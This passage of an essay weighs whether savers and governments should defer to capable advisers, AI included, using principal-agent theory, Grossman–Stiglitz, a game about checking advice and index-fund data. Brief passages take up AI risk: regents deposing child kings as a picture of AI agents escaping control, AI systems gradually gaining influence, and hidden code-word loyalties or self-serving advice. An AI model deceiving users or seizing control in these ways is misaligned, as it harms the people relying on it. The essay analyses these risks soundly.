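Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, took Hanson's example literally in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), which lists real children who had kingdoms and capable agents. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put China's Guangxu Emperor under house arrest. Athitayawong, king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, was ten years old when his chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists mostly study agents who work under strong institutions, which punish them if they go too far. If so, Hanson's argument depends on courts or rivals being able to restrain AI agents in the same way, which Armstrong doesn't think people can count on.

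One commenter objected that Armstrong had cherry-picked his cases, since advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too. If they deposed children no more often, that would be some evidence that a gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser does not make betrayal more likely. Nobody in the discussion supplied the rates, and even those wouldn't quite settle Hanson's question of whether a child does better with a clever regent or a dull one. A historian would have to compare child rulers with one another to answer that. A dull regent might be less able to seize the throne, but also less able to stop anyone else from seizing it.

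Another commenter thought that more capable agents would make both the successes and the failures bigger. This matters more for a kingdom than for a savings account, because a saver can give an adviser a tenth of her money and survive losing it, but a child king can't expect the same protection from appointing a regent for a tenth of the kingdom.

For everyday advice, Hanson's heir is still the better comparison. Courts and professional trustees protect a rich twelve-year-old today, and a trustee who empties the account may go to prison. The saver has similar protection against a human adviser. Her protection against an AI adviser depends on whether she can hold the company behind it responsible and whether anyone would notice the harm.

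### What economists have modelled

For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020) searched the economic literature extensively for Hanson's result and talked with several specialists in contract theory. They found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Economists usually model the reverse, with a consumer or worker who makes mistakes and a firm that doesn't. In most of the literature, a very smart agent faces an equally smart principal, so we can learn little from it about a twelve-year-old principal.

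They also found that small changes in the models' assumptions can change the conclusions, so a result about sales commissions may not carry over to AI advisers. And most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett gave them an example in which she doesn't. A principal pays an agent to reduce carbon dioxide, unaware that one of the available chemical reactions would indirectly kill everyone, and she could end up paying the agent to use that reaction. Garrett thought economists seldom model such cases because the conclusion follows so directly, and he warned against treating the lack of models as proof that the cases can't happen.

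Carlier and Davidson gave less weight to Armstrong's point about institutions. They expected people to stop using AI systems promptly after finding that agreements with those systems couldn't be enforced. A commenter replied that people might keep using them if the losses were small compared with the benefits.

Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether he expected enormous agency rents, and he didn't. He thought using AI agents would probably make people richer in absolute terms, unless conflict with those agents left them worse off. His concern was that ordinary rents would add up until AI systems had more influence over the future than people did. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms as long as there is no conflict. Carlier and Davidson still thought Hanson's reading of the original essay had been reasonable. The clarification brings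 Christiano closer to Hanson on the question facing a single saver, since each person may gain by following an AI adviser while everyone together gives up control, and a rule that protects one person's savings doesn't prevent that loss of control.

Hanson replied in the comments beneath Carlier and Davidson's post that the burden of argument lies with anyone who thinks AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied. He denied having claimed that the literature is strong evidence against very high rents. He dismissed "models are brittle" as a complaint that people could make about any theory in any field. He pointed out that real employers often don't know what their employees can do, and argued that if models that ignore this missed a large part of real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to write better ones. He also rejected the idea that a model is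 useless because its conclusion is obvious, since supply and demand is an obvious model too.

Hanson is right that the general complaints prove little, but the finding about weak principals is specific. He wrote that the literature "has not found" smarter agents to be more problematic, which is weak evidence if hardly anyone has studied principals who can't follow what the agent is doing. Better evidence for his view is that people constantly hire doctors, lawyers and engineers who know far more than they do, and mostly benefit. These professionals are licensed and can be sued, and their clients can get a second opinion from an equally able rival. So capability alone is no reason to refuse an adviser, at least where similar safeguards restrain it.

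### AI advisers in government

The researcher Carl Shulman made the most ambitious case for trusting AI advisers in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thinks they could greatly improve government, and his main example is the COVID-19 pandemic.

By his account, there were failures at every stage. Experts knew that another pandemic was likely, and spending around $100 billion a year on prevention would have been worthwhile, since the damage exceeded $10 trillion. When the first patients came to hospital in Wuhan, local officials had reasons to play down the outbreak. An AI adviser that everybody trusted could have told their superiors what was happening. It could also have told the officials what to do, which would have protected them from blame for doing it. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control botched its own test for the virus while preventing others from testing.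 An adviser could have shown the president how this delay would hurt him.

The vaccine example bears most directly on simple rules. Many people expected COVID-19 vaccine trials to be slow because earlier vaccine trials had been. This default looked sensible, but the earlier trials were run with less urgency and tested older kinds of vaccine than the new mRNA ones. Shulman says the people who understood the subject best were more likely to see that vaccines could come much faster. The American government paid for mass production before the trials were finished, through Operation Warp Speed, but he thinks it should have spent at least ten times as much. Some other countries haggled over the price, and he estimates that they lost 10 or 100 dollars for every dollar they saved.

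The example shows how a rule fails when conditions change and nobody revises it, but it less clearly shows the need for a very capable adviser. If paying early is worth ten times its cost when the advice is right, it breaks even when the advice has only about a one in ten chance of being right, or about one in a hundred on the higher estimate, so a mediocre adviser would have been good enough. Shulman also chose the example afterwards, knowing that the vaccines worked. A fair test would include cases where experts confidently recommended dropping a slow procedure and were wrong.

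Rob Wiblin raised several doubts when he interviewed Shulman, including that some social questions might be unanswerable without experiments, however intelligent the adviser. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such things better than others, so skill makes a difference. He later conceded that history supplies few independent examples of large events such as recessions. An AI can learn from millions of games of Go but from only one world economy. He expects AI to forecast the economy much better than today's forecasters, though not nearly as well as it could with billions of planets to study. For a saver, this means that an adviser's superb record on other subjects may not extend to predicting the next crash.

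Wiblin also doubted that people would believe a good adviser, given what they believe now. Shulman thought leaders could benefit without persuading everyone, because they want results and could use systems their own allies had built or audited. Wiblin's last objection was that politics is about power, and an opposition party might ask its AI how to delay a vaccine until after an election. Shulman replied that such tactics work only when voters blame the wrong people. He said the political effect could be enormous if even 5 per cent of voters used honest AI to find out who was responsible and voted accordingly.

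If AI advice would shield officials from blame, as he suggests, that protection could help a cautious official do the right thing. But it could also give her a reason to follow the advice when she has good grounds for thinking it wrong.

Shulman thinks people should defer to an AI only if they can verify its honesty, either themselves or through people they trust. He calls the ability of different parties to trust that honesty "a potentially absolutely critical linchpin", and gives the example of a government that asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets an answer that favours OpenAI. Rival parties might each train or audit their own system and see whether the answers agree. At the time of the interview, he thought it very difficult to be sure that a system from another company or country had no hidden loyalty that a secret code word could activate. His view is fairly close to that of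 people who would defer only where somebody checks. He differs from them mostly in how much he expects to gain once the checking works.

### The premises of deference

Good's theorem supports listening to an adviser, but deferring means letting the adviser choose. An ideal reasoner who hears the adviser's opinion and then chooses for herself does at least as well on average as she would by deferring, because she can always choose what the adviser would have chosen. Deference makes sense for people who lack the time or skill to combine the adviser's opinion with what they already know.

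*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deferring to an expert as preferring to make any decision with the expert's probabilities instead of your own. The paper proves that this is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. An expert can meet this condition even while unsure of being the better judge.

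The word "any" makes this hard to satisfy. Suppose the saver would give every idea a 50 per cent chance of being sound, while her adviser can pick out a group of which 80 per cent are sound. He knows more than she does, but he is overconfident and gives each of these ideas a 95 per cent chance. When the possible gain and loss are equal, she does well to use his figure. When she stands to gain 2 or lose 10, she needs a chance above 83 per cent to come out ahead on average, even if the advice is free. His figure would lead her to accept a bet that loses 0.4 on average, while her own cruder estimate would lead her to decline it. She can defer to him on the first kind of decision and not on the second, or learn to mark his figures down.

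A person can also defer on some subjects and not others. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, you should trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. The saver might defer to an AI adviser about tax law and keep her rule for choosing investments.

Their condition covers the expert's beliefs and leaves the goals to the person deferring. But an adviser that makes the decision itself brings its own goals. The case for deferring therefore needs a second premise, that the adviser wants what the person deferring wants, or that courts and competitors will make it act as if it did. Hanson relies on courts and competitors, which Armstrong's child kings did not have.

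The principal also needs grounds for believing both premises that are independent of the adviser. A patient can look to the doctor's licence and the experience of other patients. Someone using a new AI model may have little beyond the company's claims and her impression of a few conversations, and Alexander's argument gives her reason to distrust that impression.

Even when all of this holds, the gain from deferring depends on how good the default is. Officials in 2020 had a poor default, so a trustworthy adviser could have helped them a lot. A saver with a cheap index fund already has a good one, so an adviser can improve on it only with much more knowledge than she has.

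## The case for deferring only where somebody checks

A saver who buys an index fund usually hasn't studied the companies in it. She still pays roughly what their shares are worth, because other investors have studied them and bid the prices up or down. So even her simple rule relies on strangers checking. People who take the third position think she can rely on an adviser in the same way, following recommendations she couldn't judge herself as long as somebody who can judge them spends money to check. But everyone would rather somebody else paid for the checking. Economists first worked out the consequences of this by studying share prices.

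### Why prices can't reveal everything

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, by the economists Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), starts from a contradiction in the idea that share prices already reflect everything anyone could find out. If they did, research would earn nothing and investors would stop doing it, so prices would have no research to reflect.

Their model has a safe asset with a known return and a risky one that returns

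u = θ + ε.

A trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, for example by studying a company's accounts. Nobody can learn ε in advance. All traders start out alike, and each decides whether to pay. Those who pay are informed, and the rest see only the price.

The uninformed traders aren't fools. They know from long experience how prices and returns go together, so they take a high price as a sign that informed traders have seen good news. They can't be sure, because the amount of the asset for sale, x, also varies at random, and they don't see it. The price may be high because θ is high or because few shares are on offer. What they can work out from the price is a blurred version of θ:

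w = θ − (aσ²/λ)(x − average x).

Here λ is the share of traders who are informed, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and σ² is the variance of ε. The second term, the blur, shrinks as λ rises, because more people trading on θ move the price further. It also shrinks as a or σ² falls, because informed traders then place bigger bets.

As more traders pay for information, each gets less for the money. The price gives more away to people who haven't paid, and more informed traders share the profits from trading with fewer uninformed ones. The share of informed traders therefore settles where both groups do equally well after counting the cost. In the model this happens when

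Var(u given the price) / Var(u given θ) = e^(2ac).

The left side compares the uncertainty faced by uninformed traders with that faced by informed traders. Suppose θ and ε each have a variance of 1. An informed trader then faces a variance of 1, and someone who learned nothing from the price would face 2. If the cost of information makes the right side 1.25, uninformed traders must face a variance of 1.25, so the price reveals three-quarters of the variance in θ. Informed traders recover the cost of their research by trading on the quarter that stays hidden. If information falls to about a fifth of its former cost, the right side drops to 1.05 and the price reveals 95 per cent. If information costs enough to push the right side above 2, nobody buys it.

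The random variation in supply doesn't appear in this condition. More variation makes the price less informative at first, but that makes research more profitable, so more traders become informed until the price is exactly as informative as before.

If supply doesn't vary, the model has no equilibrium. As soon as anyone traded on θ, the price would reveal it exactly. Each informed trader is too small to affect the price, so he could stop paying for the information and do just as well, and all of them would stop. The price would then reveal nothing, and someone would gain by paying again. The model also has no equilibrium if θ is all there is to know.

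Grossman and Stiglitz proved this for one convenient case, with normally distributed returns and a particular attitude to risk. They did not determine how much research would be best for society.

### More money in index funds

Indexing was still rare when they wrote. *Powering Past Peak Passive* (2024), whose author had some support from a trade body for investment advisers, reports that by the end of 2023 index funds held more money in shares than active funds. It also cites an estimate that passive investors, including institutions that track an index without using a fund, owned 33.5 per cent of the American stock market. All of these investors rely on prices set by other people's research.

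*On Index Investing* (Coles, Heath and Ringgenberg, 2022) adds index investors to the Grossman–Stiglitz model. When indexing gets cheaper, more people index and fewer do research. But if prices became less accurate, research would pay better, so some of the remaining active investors would do more of it. In the model, this continues until prices are as accurate as before.

They tested this on companies that moved between two American share indexes, the Russell 1000 for larger companies and the Russell 2000 for smaller ones. When a company dropped from the bottom of the Russell 1000 to the top of the Russell 2000, index funds bought about 2 per cent more of its shares, and active funds sold about as much. Google searches about the company then fell by 3.8 per cent, views of its filings on the regulator's website by 14.1 per cent, and analysts' reports by 10.8 per cent. Yet prices were no less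 accurate on several measures, such as how slowly they responded to earnings announcements.

*Passive Ownership and Price Informativeness* (Sammon, 2025) finds that thirty years of growth in passive ownership reduced the information in prices ahead of earnings announcements by about a quarter of its average, or a sixth of its standard deviation. This may be compatible with what Coles and colleagues found. Their tests could reliably detect effects of between a sixth and a third of a standard deviation. If it took thirty years of indexing to produce an effect of a sixth, those tests would probably have missed the effect of a 2 per cent shift.

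*How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* (Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche, 2025) estimates that when some investors become passive and stop responding to prices by buying cheap shares and selling expensive ones, the others respond more, but this offsets only two-thirds of the change. It also estimates that active investing fell by 32 per cent over twenty years, which left demand for individual shares 11 per cent less responsive to price. The effect may differ between the market as a whole and the companies in it. In the model in *The equilibrium consequences of indexing* (Bond and García, 2021), cheaper indexing makes the price of the whole index less accurate but makes companies' prices more accurate relative to one another.

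Free-riding on other people's research seems to have done moderate harm so far. This gives the saver little reason to change her behaviour, because her money is too small to affect prices and any extra reward for research goes to people who are good at it. Checking fund managers' records is the way to find out whether they are good enough to earn back their fees.

### A checking game

The users of an adviser can free-ride in the same way. A small game with invented numbers illustrates how, but it is not evidence about any real adviser.

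An adviser sends the same recommendation to n users. The advice can be sound or bad. The adviser gains g from bad advice if nobody catches it and loses F, through lost business or a fine, if somebody does. Each user can check the advice at a cost k, and a check always finds bad advice. A user who follows bad advice loses L compared with following her default policy. A user who catches bad advice warns the others in time, so nobody follows it.

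With one user, neither side can settle on a fixed habit. If she always checked, the adviser would never send bad advice and her checks would be wasted effort. If she never checked, the adviser would always send it. So each side has to be unpredictable, which makes sense only if both of its options are equally good. Let b be the probability that the advice is bad. A check costs her k and saves her bL on average, so she is indifferent when

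bL = k, or b = k/L.

Let q be the probability that she checks. Bad advice earns the adviser g(1 − q) and costs Fq on average, so the adviser is indifferent when

g(1 − q) = Fq, or q = g/(g + F).

If k is 1 and L is 20, 5 per cent of the advice is bad. The penalty F does not affect this figure, because the user checks less when the penalty is heavier.

Now let each of n users check with probability x. The adviser cares only whether anybody checks, so the probability that nobody does has to be

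(1 − x)ⁿ = F/(g + F).

For a user, a check is useful only if the advice is bad and none of the other n − 1 users has looked. She is indifferent when

bL(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ = k.

Putting the two together gives

b = (k/L) × ((g + F)/F)^((n − 1)/n).

With one user the exponent is zero, which leaves k/L. As n grows the exponent approaches 1, and b rises towards (k/L)(g + F)/F. These are the results when k is 1 and L is 20:

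| Users | Bad advice if F = g | Chance that each user checks | Bad advice if F = g/9 | Chance that each user checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 5% | 90% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 29% | 15.8% | 68% |
| 10 | 9.3% | 6.7% | 39.7% | 21% |
| 100 | 9.9% | 0.7% | 48.9% | 2.3% |
| Very many | nearly 10% | nearly 0% | nearly 50% | nearly 0% |

The chance that at least one user checks doesn't depend on the number of users. It is 50 per cent when F equals g and 90 per cent when F is a ninth of g. But because each user expects the others to check, the advice has to be bad more often before she will check it herself.

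Each user bears an average cost of k, however many users there are, because she is indifferent between paying k for a check and risking that nobody else checks. A hundred users therefore bear a hundred times the cost of one, although a single check could have served them all. Free-riding eliminates the savings from sharing a check, and users also get sound advice less often.

The users would do much better to hire an auditor with orders to check the advice with a probability slightly above g/(g + F). The adviser would then have no reason to send bad advice. If F equals g and there are a hundred users, each would pay about k/200. The orders must be binding, because an auditor free to choose would notice that the advice was always sound and stop checking.

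Even without an auditor, it helps if everyone knows whose job it is to check. If all the users leave the checking to one of them, the rate of bad advice falls back to 5 per cent. If that user is a pension fund that would lose 1,000 instead of 20, the rate falls to 0.1 per cent. Small savers who get the same advice are then safer too, unless the adviser can recognise the pension fund and treat it better.

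The game leaves out a lot. It treats g as fixed, but an adviser with more users usually has more to gain by cheating them. If each deceived user is worth 1 to the adviser and the penalty is always 50, about 10 per cent of the advice is bad with 50 users and about 50 per cent with 450. Users in the game also can't return to their default policy. If sound advice is worth 2 more to them than the default, they gain nothing on average by following the advice once half of it is bad.

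Real checks miss things, and many errors aren't deliberate. An AI model that is wrong because of faulty training data isn't weighing g against F, though the company deciding how much to spend on testing may be. Warnings may also arrive only after everyone has acted. Nobody can then free-ride on them, so users check for their own sake and bad advice stays at 5 per cent. Quick warnings weaken the motive to check, just as prices that reveal information weaken the motive to do research.

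### Whether others have really looked

Charitable donors have run into this problem. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Linch (2023) describes reviewing applications for the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on risks to humanity's future. Some donors told the fund they had paid for a project because they were confident the fund would support it and they could provide the money faster. In several cases, the fund had already rejected the project.

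The donors couldn't easily find out, because the fund often can't publish its reasons. One academic applied for money and described the proposed work as a new line of research. None of the fund's reviewers knew the field, so Linch found a scientist in a neighbouring one, who said such work was common there. A donor who read only the application would have missed this.

In a comment on the post, Michael Dickens proposed a rule of thumb that you should defer more in fields where most people investigate for themselves, and investigate more in fields where people mostly defer to one another. His impression was that venture capitalists mostly defer, since most won't back a company until somebody else has. Another commenter, Niki Kotsenko, recognised this as Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning.

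The checking game turns the rule into a calculation. Checking is worthwhile if

bL × (probability that nobody else catches the problem) > k.

If 10 per cent of the advice is bad, L is 20 and k is 1, a user should check unless the others would catch bad advice at least half the time.

Dickens also supposed that there is an equilibrium in which everyone defers on some percentage of decisions, and wrongly inferred that you should defer on the same percentage. In the Grossman–Stiglitz equilibrium, people do equally well whether or not they buy information, so nobody gains by copying the average. When some people can check more easily than others, they should do most of the checking.

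To use the rule, you have to know what other people did, and the donors had only guessed. If a million people follow an AI adviser, you can't tell from that number whether many of them tested it or each assumed that the others had. It is more useful to find one person who can explain what they tested and what result would have stopped them from following it.

Scott Alexander suggested in the same discussion that funders set up a private channel to ask one another about applicants, and Linch replied that they were working on one. A commenter called Yellow objected that one person's judgement would then spread through the network and replace everyone else's independent judgement. Linch partly agreed, and would not pass on a verdict about published work that another funder could assess, but thought funders should share what the others couldn't easily learn, such as an outside expert's opinion.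 This is a sensible policy for users of an adviser too, because people who are given evidence, and not just a verdict, can still disagree instead of simply adding to the number who hold that verdict.

People can also check too much. Linch was looking into concerns about one applicant when another funder paid for the project, apparently without the same investigation, and the concerns came to nothing. Austin, who works on the funding platform Manifund, argued that checking matters less when the best projects do far more good than the worst do harm. In his example, out of a hundred projects, one gains 1,000, four lose 100 each and the rest do nothing, so a funder who backs them all gains 600 overall. If two gain 1,000 each and three lose 1,000 each, the same funder loses 1,000 overall, and careful screening is much more useful.

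### How advice differs from a price

An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it. If he is right, he makes money, and his sale moves the price everyone sees closer to the share's true value, even though he didn't mean to inform anyone. A saver who discovers that her AI adviser is wrong about a pension rule benefits by ignoring the advice, but she usually does nothing more, so the next user gets the same wrong answer. No market price combines what users have learned about the advice, so to warn others she would have to spend her own time writing a complaint or a review.

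The checking game assumes that one discovery warns everyone, which is optimistic. Without warnings, each user has to make the same check separately. Some people do profit from publicising an adviser's mistakes, including rival companies, journalists and lawyers looking for clients, and they are the closest equivalent to informed traders in a market. The saver has more reason to defer on a question such as the fees on a popular fund, where these people would notice an error and gain by exposing it, than on a question about her own unusual circumstances.

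Markets also bring together people who make different mistakes, whereas copies of one AI model make the same ones. Suppose two advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 81 per cent of the time and both are wrong 1 per cent of the time. When they agree, they are therefore right in 81 cases out of 82, or about 99 per cent. If they are copies that always make the same errors, their agreement is still right only 90 per cent of the time, so asking the second does not check the first.

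One advantage of shared errors is that checking one copy of an AI model checks every copy. If someone finds a flaw in the model, every user who hears about it benefits, whereas finding that one human financial planner is incompetent reveals little about other planners. A competent central auditor is therefore more useful for AI advice than for human advice. How far anyone can carry out such checks today is a separate question.

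Simonian (2026), in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, thinks AI may make prices in some markets less accurate, although in the Grossman–Stiglitz model prices become more accurate as information gets cheaper. An investor can now use a language model to search thousands of company documents for patterns at almost no cost. But if she tests 10,000 worthless patterns at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 500 will look useful by chance. The main expense is then finding out which patterns are real. If many investors use similar models, they may also mistake the same false pattern for a real one and trade on it together.

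Simonian supports this mostly with reasoning and hypothetical curves, so it is a warning about what could happen, not a measurement. But his point about updates applies to advisers. Developers keep changing their models, so an investor who wants a ten-year record before she trusts an adviser may never get one. By the time she has enough results to judge one version, she may be using another.

### Who supplies the facts

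People who check advice need reliable sources to check it against, and AI advisers depend on many of the same sources. In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) examine whether anyone will keep producing these sources. In their model, publishers such as newspapers earn money when people visit them, and they have to keep producing information because it goes out of date.

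AI makes existing information easier to find and use, which could raise or lower the amount that publishers produce. But it also answers questions that would otherwise have sent readers to the publisher, and this always lowers production. With the numbers that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use to draw their diagrams, the long-run stock of information falls by about a fifth when the share of attention that AI diverts rises from 20 to 40 per cent. If AI diverts more than about half, publishers can no longer replace what goes out of date and the stock falls to nothing, which they call an information collapse.

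AI's mistakes help prevent such a collapse, because people who can't fully rely on an answer still go back to the source. As the answers become more reliable, fewer people do, so an adviser can undermine its own sources by improving, much as an accurate market price removes the reward for research.

A second version of the model includes lies, which are cheaper to produce than truths. Some readers can spot lies without effort, and the others can't spot them at all. Suppose a lie costs 40 per cent as much to produce as a truth, and the value of new information is otherwise as in the diagrams. If at least 60 per cent of readers can spot lies, publishers produce none, which also protects the readers who can't spot them. If only half can, lies make up about 56 per cent of new information. Readers who rely on other people to check can therefore lose their protection quickly once too few people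 are able to do so.

In *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem"* (2025), the economist Wei Li discusses the limits of the model. News depends on attention, but patents, subscriptions and grants pay for much other knowledge, so AI may threaten that knowledge less. Li adds that readers can't tell how large the effects would be without realistic estimates of the quantities involved, and suggests letting the share of readers who spot lies depend on how hard it is for them to verify a claim. For a saver, AI is a greater danger to independent fund reviews, which often rely on advertising for income, than to company accounts, which companies must publish by law.

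### Giving advisers a stake

Hanson, who doubts that smarter agents serve people worse, proposes that advisers lose money when their clients do badly, an approach that relies less on anyone judging the advice. In *Robin's Birthday*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with the philosopher Agnes Callard and their guest Arnold Brooks, he starts with medicine. A doctor paid for each treatment has a reason to do too much, and one paid a fixed monthly amount has a reason to do too little. Hanson would have the same company sell a patient both health and life insurance, so that it pays for her treatment but also pays out if she dies.

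Suppose a treatment costs $30,000 and lowers her risk of dying by one percentage point. If the company would owe $1 million on her death, the treatment saves the company $10,000 on average, so the company has a financial reason to refuse. If it would owe $5 million, the average saving is $50,000, and the company has a reason to pay. This is why Hanson would give her more life insurance than she would buy for her family's sake, with a third party helping to finance the arrangement.

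Lawyers already offer something similar. A lawyer who works for 40 per cent of the winnings has no reason to accept a hopeless case, so his refusal is good advice, whereas one who charges by the hour may tell the client to sue anyway. But the share is still an imperfect incentive, because the lawyer gains from an extra hour's work only if it raises the winnings by more than two and a half times what the hour costs him. He may therefore do less than the client would like.

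Hanson finds it hard to interest people in the idea. After weeks of lectures on health economics, his students agree it would work but show no enthusiasm. Callard thinks trust involves agreeing not to check certain things, so anyone who proposes better incentives seems to be spreading distrust. Brooks suggests people want a doctor who cares about them, and take an obvious financial motive as a sign that the doctor doesn't. Hanson answers that doctors and lawyers already work for pay. These objections may explain why few people ask for such contracts, but they don't show that the contracts would lead to worse advice.

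In the checking game, a stake works even when nobody looks. If the adviser has to pay s whenever a user follows bad advice, then bad advice that passes is worth only g − s to the adviser. With many users, the rate of bad advice becomes

(k/L)(g − s + F)/F.

When F is a ninth of g, a stake of half g reduces bad advice from 50 per cent to 27.5 per cent. A stake larger than g eliminates it.

An investment adviser's stake has to include losses as well as gains. Suppose an adviser receives 20 per cent of whatever the saver earns above the index fund and pays nothing if she earns less. An adviser with no skill can recommend gambles that are equally likely to beat the fund by 10 percentage points or trail it by 10, and collect an average of 1 per cent of her savings a year. If the adviser must also cover 20 per cent of any shortfall, the average payment is zero, and an unskilled adviser has no reason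 to offer the deal.

Luck evens out over enough years and clients, so there is no need to decide whether a particular year's result was luck or skill. Somebody does have to compare the results with the default policy, and the adviser has to be able to pay. Bad retirement advice may cause harm over thirty years, and the company may have closed by then. Copies of one AI model share their errors, so a company that owed money to one saver could owe it to thousands of others at the same time. It would need to set aside enough in advance to pay them all.

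## Whether expert stock-picking beats an index fund

Fund managers have competed publicly with the simple rule of buying an index fund for decades, and researchers began measuring experts' results even earlier. Ganti (2026), in *Measuring the Managers*, traces the practice to 1933, when the economist Alfred Cowles found that even the best forecasters' records looked more like luck than skill. Most of the evidence since then favours the index fund. Part of the reason is arithmetic that holds however skilled the managers are.

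### Sharpe's arithmetic

Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, divides the investors in a market into two groups. Passive investors hold every security in proportion to its total value, and everyone else is active. If passive investors own a fraction w of the market, then

market return = w × (passive return) + (1 − w) × (active return).

Before costs, passive investors earn the market return because they hold each stock in proportion to its share of the market. Active investors hold the rest of the market, so as a group they must also earn the market return before costs. They pay more for research and trading, so after costs they earn less as a group than passive investors.

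Suppose the market returns 8 per cent a year, active investing costs 1 per cent and an index fund costs 0.05 per cent. The average active investor gets 7 per cent and the indexer gets 7.95 per cent. Over thirty years at these rates, $10,000 would grow to about $76,000 for the active investor and $99,000 for the indexer. Better research wouldn't help active investors as a group, since one can beat the market only if another falls behind it.

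The arithmetic applies to the average actively managed dollar, so it doesn't determine how many managers beat the market. The managers who beat passive investors could even hold most of the actively managed money, although Sharpe says they must hold a minority. For example, if nine of ten equal-sized managers each beat the market by half a percentage point after costs and the tenth trailed it by 14.5 points, the average would still be 1 point below the market.

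Sharpe's argument also doesn't show which active investors lose to the index. He accepts that professional managers could beat it as a group if amateurs did badly enough, so a saver deciding whether to hire a professional has to look at professionals' records.

In *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, Pedersen (2018) disputes the premise that passive investors earn the market return. Companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and index publishers replace some companies with others. An investor who wants to keep holding the whole market therefore has to trade, possibly at prices that favour the active investors on the other side. Sharpe mentioned such trades only in a footnote. Pedersen calculates that between 1926 and 2015, keeping up with the American stock market meant trading about 7.6 per cent of a portfolio a year, although this figure includes mergers that may not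 have required any trading.

Index changes cost index funds money because other investors know the funds will have to buy. Pedersen cites an estimate that shares joining the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by an average of 8.8 per cent between the announcement and the day they joined, while shares leaving it fell by 15.1 per cent. The same research put the cost to index investors at a minimum of 0.21 to 0.28 percentage points a year. This cost lowers the return of the index itself rather than appearing as a fee, because the index adds shares after their prices have risen and removes them after their prices have fallen.

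Suppose that in the example indexers lose 0.25 points a year to active investors and own a third of the market, about the share that passive investors hold in the United States. The indexer now gets 7.70 per cent. Active investors own twice as much of the market, so they gain half as many points, 0.125, and get 7.125 per cent on average, still less than the indexer. But if indexers owned three-quarters of the market and still lost 0.25 points, active investors would gain 0.75 points and get 7.75 per cent, slightly more than the indexers.

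Pedersen works for AQR, an investment firm, so he has an interest in the answer. But he calls the cheap index fund one of the most investor-friendly inventions in finance, and he doesn't want expensive managers to use his article as an excuse. He shows that active managers as a group could be worth paying, but whether they are depends on what they charge.

### The record to mid-2026

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500, has compared active funds with indexes since 2002 in reports called SPIVA scorecards. Edwards explains the method in *SPIVA By the Numbers*. The firm lists the active funds on sale at the start of a period and counts how many survive to the end and beat their index. All the others count as failures, including funds that closed or merged.

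In 2024, 65 per cent of American large-company funds trailed the S&P 500. InvestmentNews' *Active managers stumble again in 2025 as large caps dominate* (2026) reports that the figure rose to 79 per cent in 2025. *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) puts it at 67 per cent for the first half of 2026. That half-year should have suited stock-pickers, because smaller companies did much better than the S&P 500 and managers could buy some. A majority of these funds beat the index in only three of the 25 years on record.

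Actively managed funds do worse over longer periods. Over the five years to the end of 2025, 89 per cent of large-company funds trailed their index. Swedroe reports in *Active Management's Persistent Failure* that over twenty years 95 per cent of all American share funds trailed a broader index, the S&P 1500. Only 47.3 per cent of the funds lasted the full twenty years, and about one in nine of those beat the index.

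Counting funds gives a tiny fund the same weight as a giant one, whereas Sharpe's arithmetic weights them by the money they hold. Over the twenty years, the average fund trailed by 2.59 percentage points a year, but the average dollar trailed by 1.47. The two measures can even give opposite results. In 2025, 82.5 per cent of the large-company funds that Ganti classes as "core" trailed the S&P 500, which returned 17.9 per cent. Yet the average dollar in the core funds as a group earned 19.7 per cent, because the biggest funds did well. This doesn't contradict Sharpe, because these funds are only some of the market's active investors.

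S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes these figures, makes money from indexing. VettaFi's *Indexing Industry Revenues Hit Record $7.2bn as ETFs Power Growth in 2025* (2026) puts the firm's 2025 revenue at $1.85 billion and names fees based on index funds' assets as a main source of the industry's growth. The scorecards' fund data come from the University of Chicago and the method is public, so the results would be hard to invent. But the firm chooses which index to compare each fund with, and it has chosen to count closed funds as failures.

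The research firm Morningstar uses a different test, comparing active funds with actual index funds, which charge fees. Morningstar sells indexes, but it also rates active funds. It found that just over 40 per cent of active funds survived and beat their passive rivals in the year to June 2026. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026) reports that, by Morningstar's test, 25 per cent of active funds succeeded over ten years. The figure was 33 per cent for the cheapest fifth of funds and 20 per cent for the most expensive fifth.

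These success rates, which already account for fees, serve as the probability of sound advice in the formula for break-even trust. If a saver picks an active fund at random and has a 25 per cent chance of beating the index fund, her average gain when she wins must be at least three times her average loss when she doesn't for her to break even. Only 5 per cent of funds that buy large, fast-growing companies succeeded, so the gain would have to be at least 19 times the loss. But Morningstar found that the winners in that category gained little, while the worst losers fell very far behind.

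### Fees and the better categories

Fees explain only part of the failure. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, in *SPIVA® Institutional Scorecard*, add each fund's annual charges back to its returns and count again. These are the shares of American mutual funds that trailed their index over the ten years to the end of 2025:

| Type of fund | After fees | Before fees |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 86% | 78% |
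| Medium-sized companies | 81% | 63% |
| Small companies | 76% | 56% |
| Small, fast-growing companies | 66% | 44% |
| Emerging-market shares | 88% | 70% |
| High-yield bonds | 87% | 50% |
| Medium-term investment-grade bonds | 56% | 19% |
| Global bonds | 59% | 13% |

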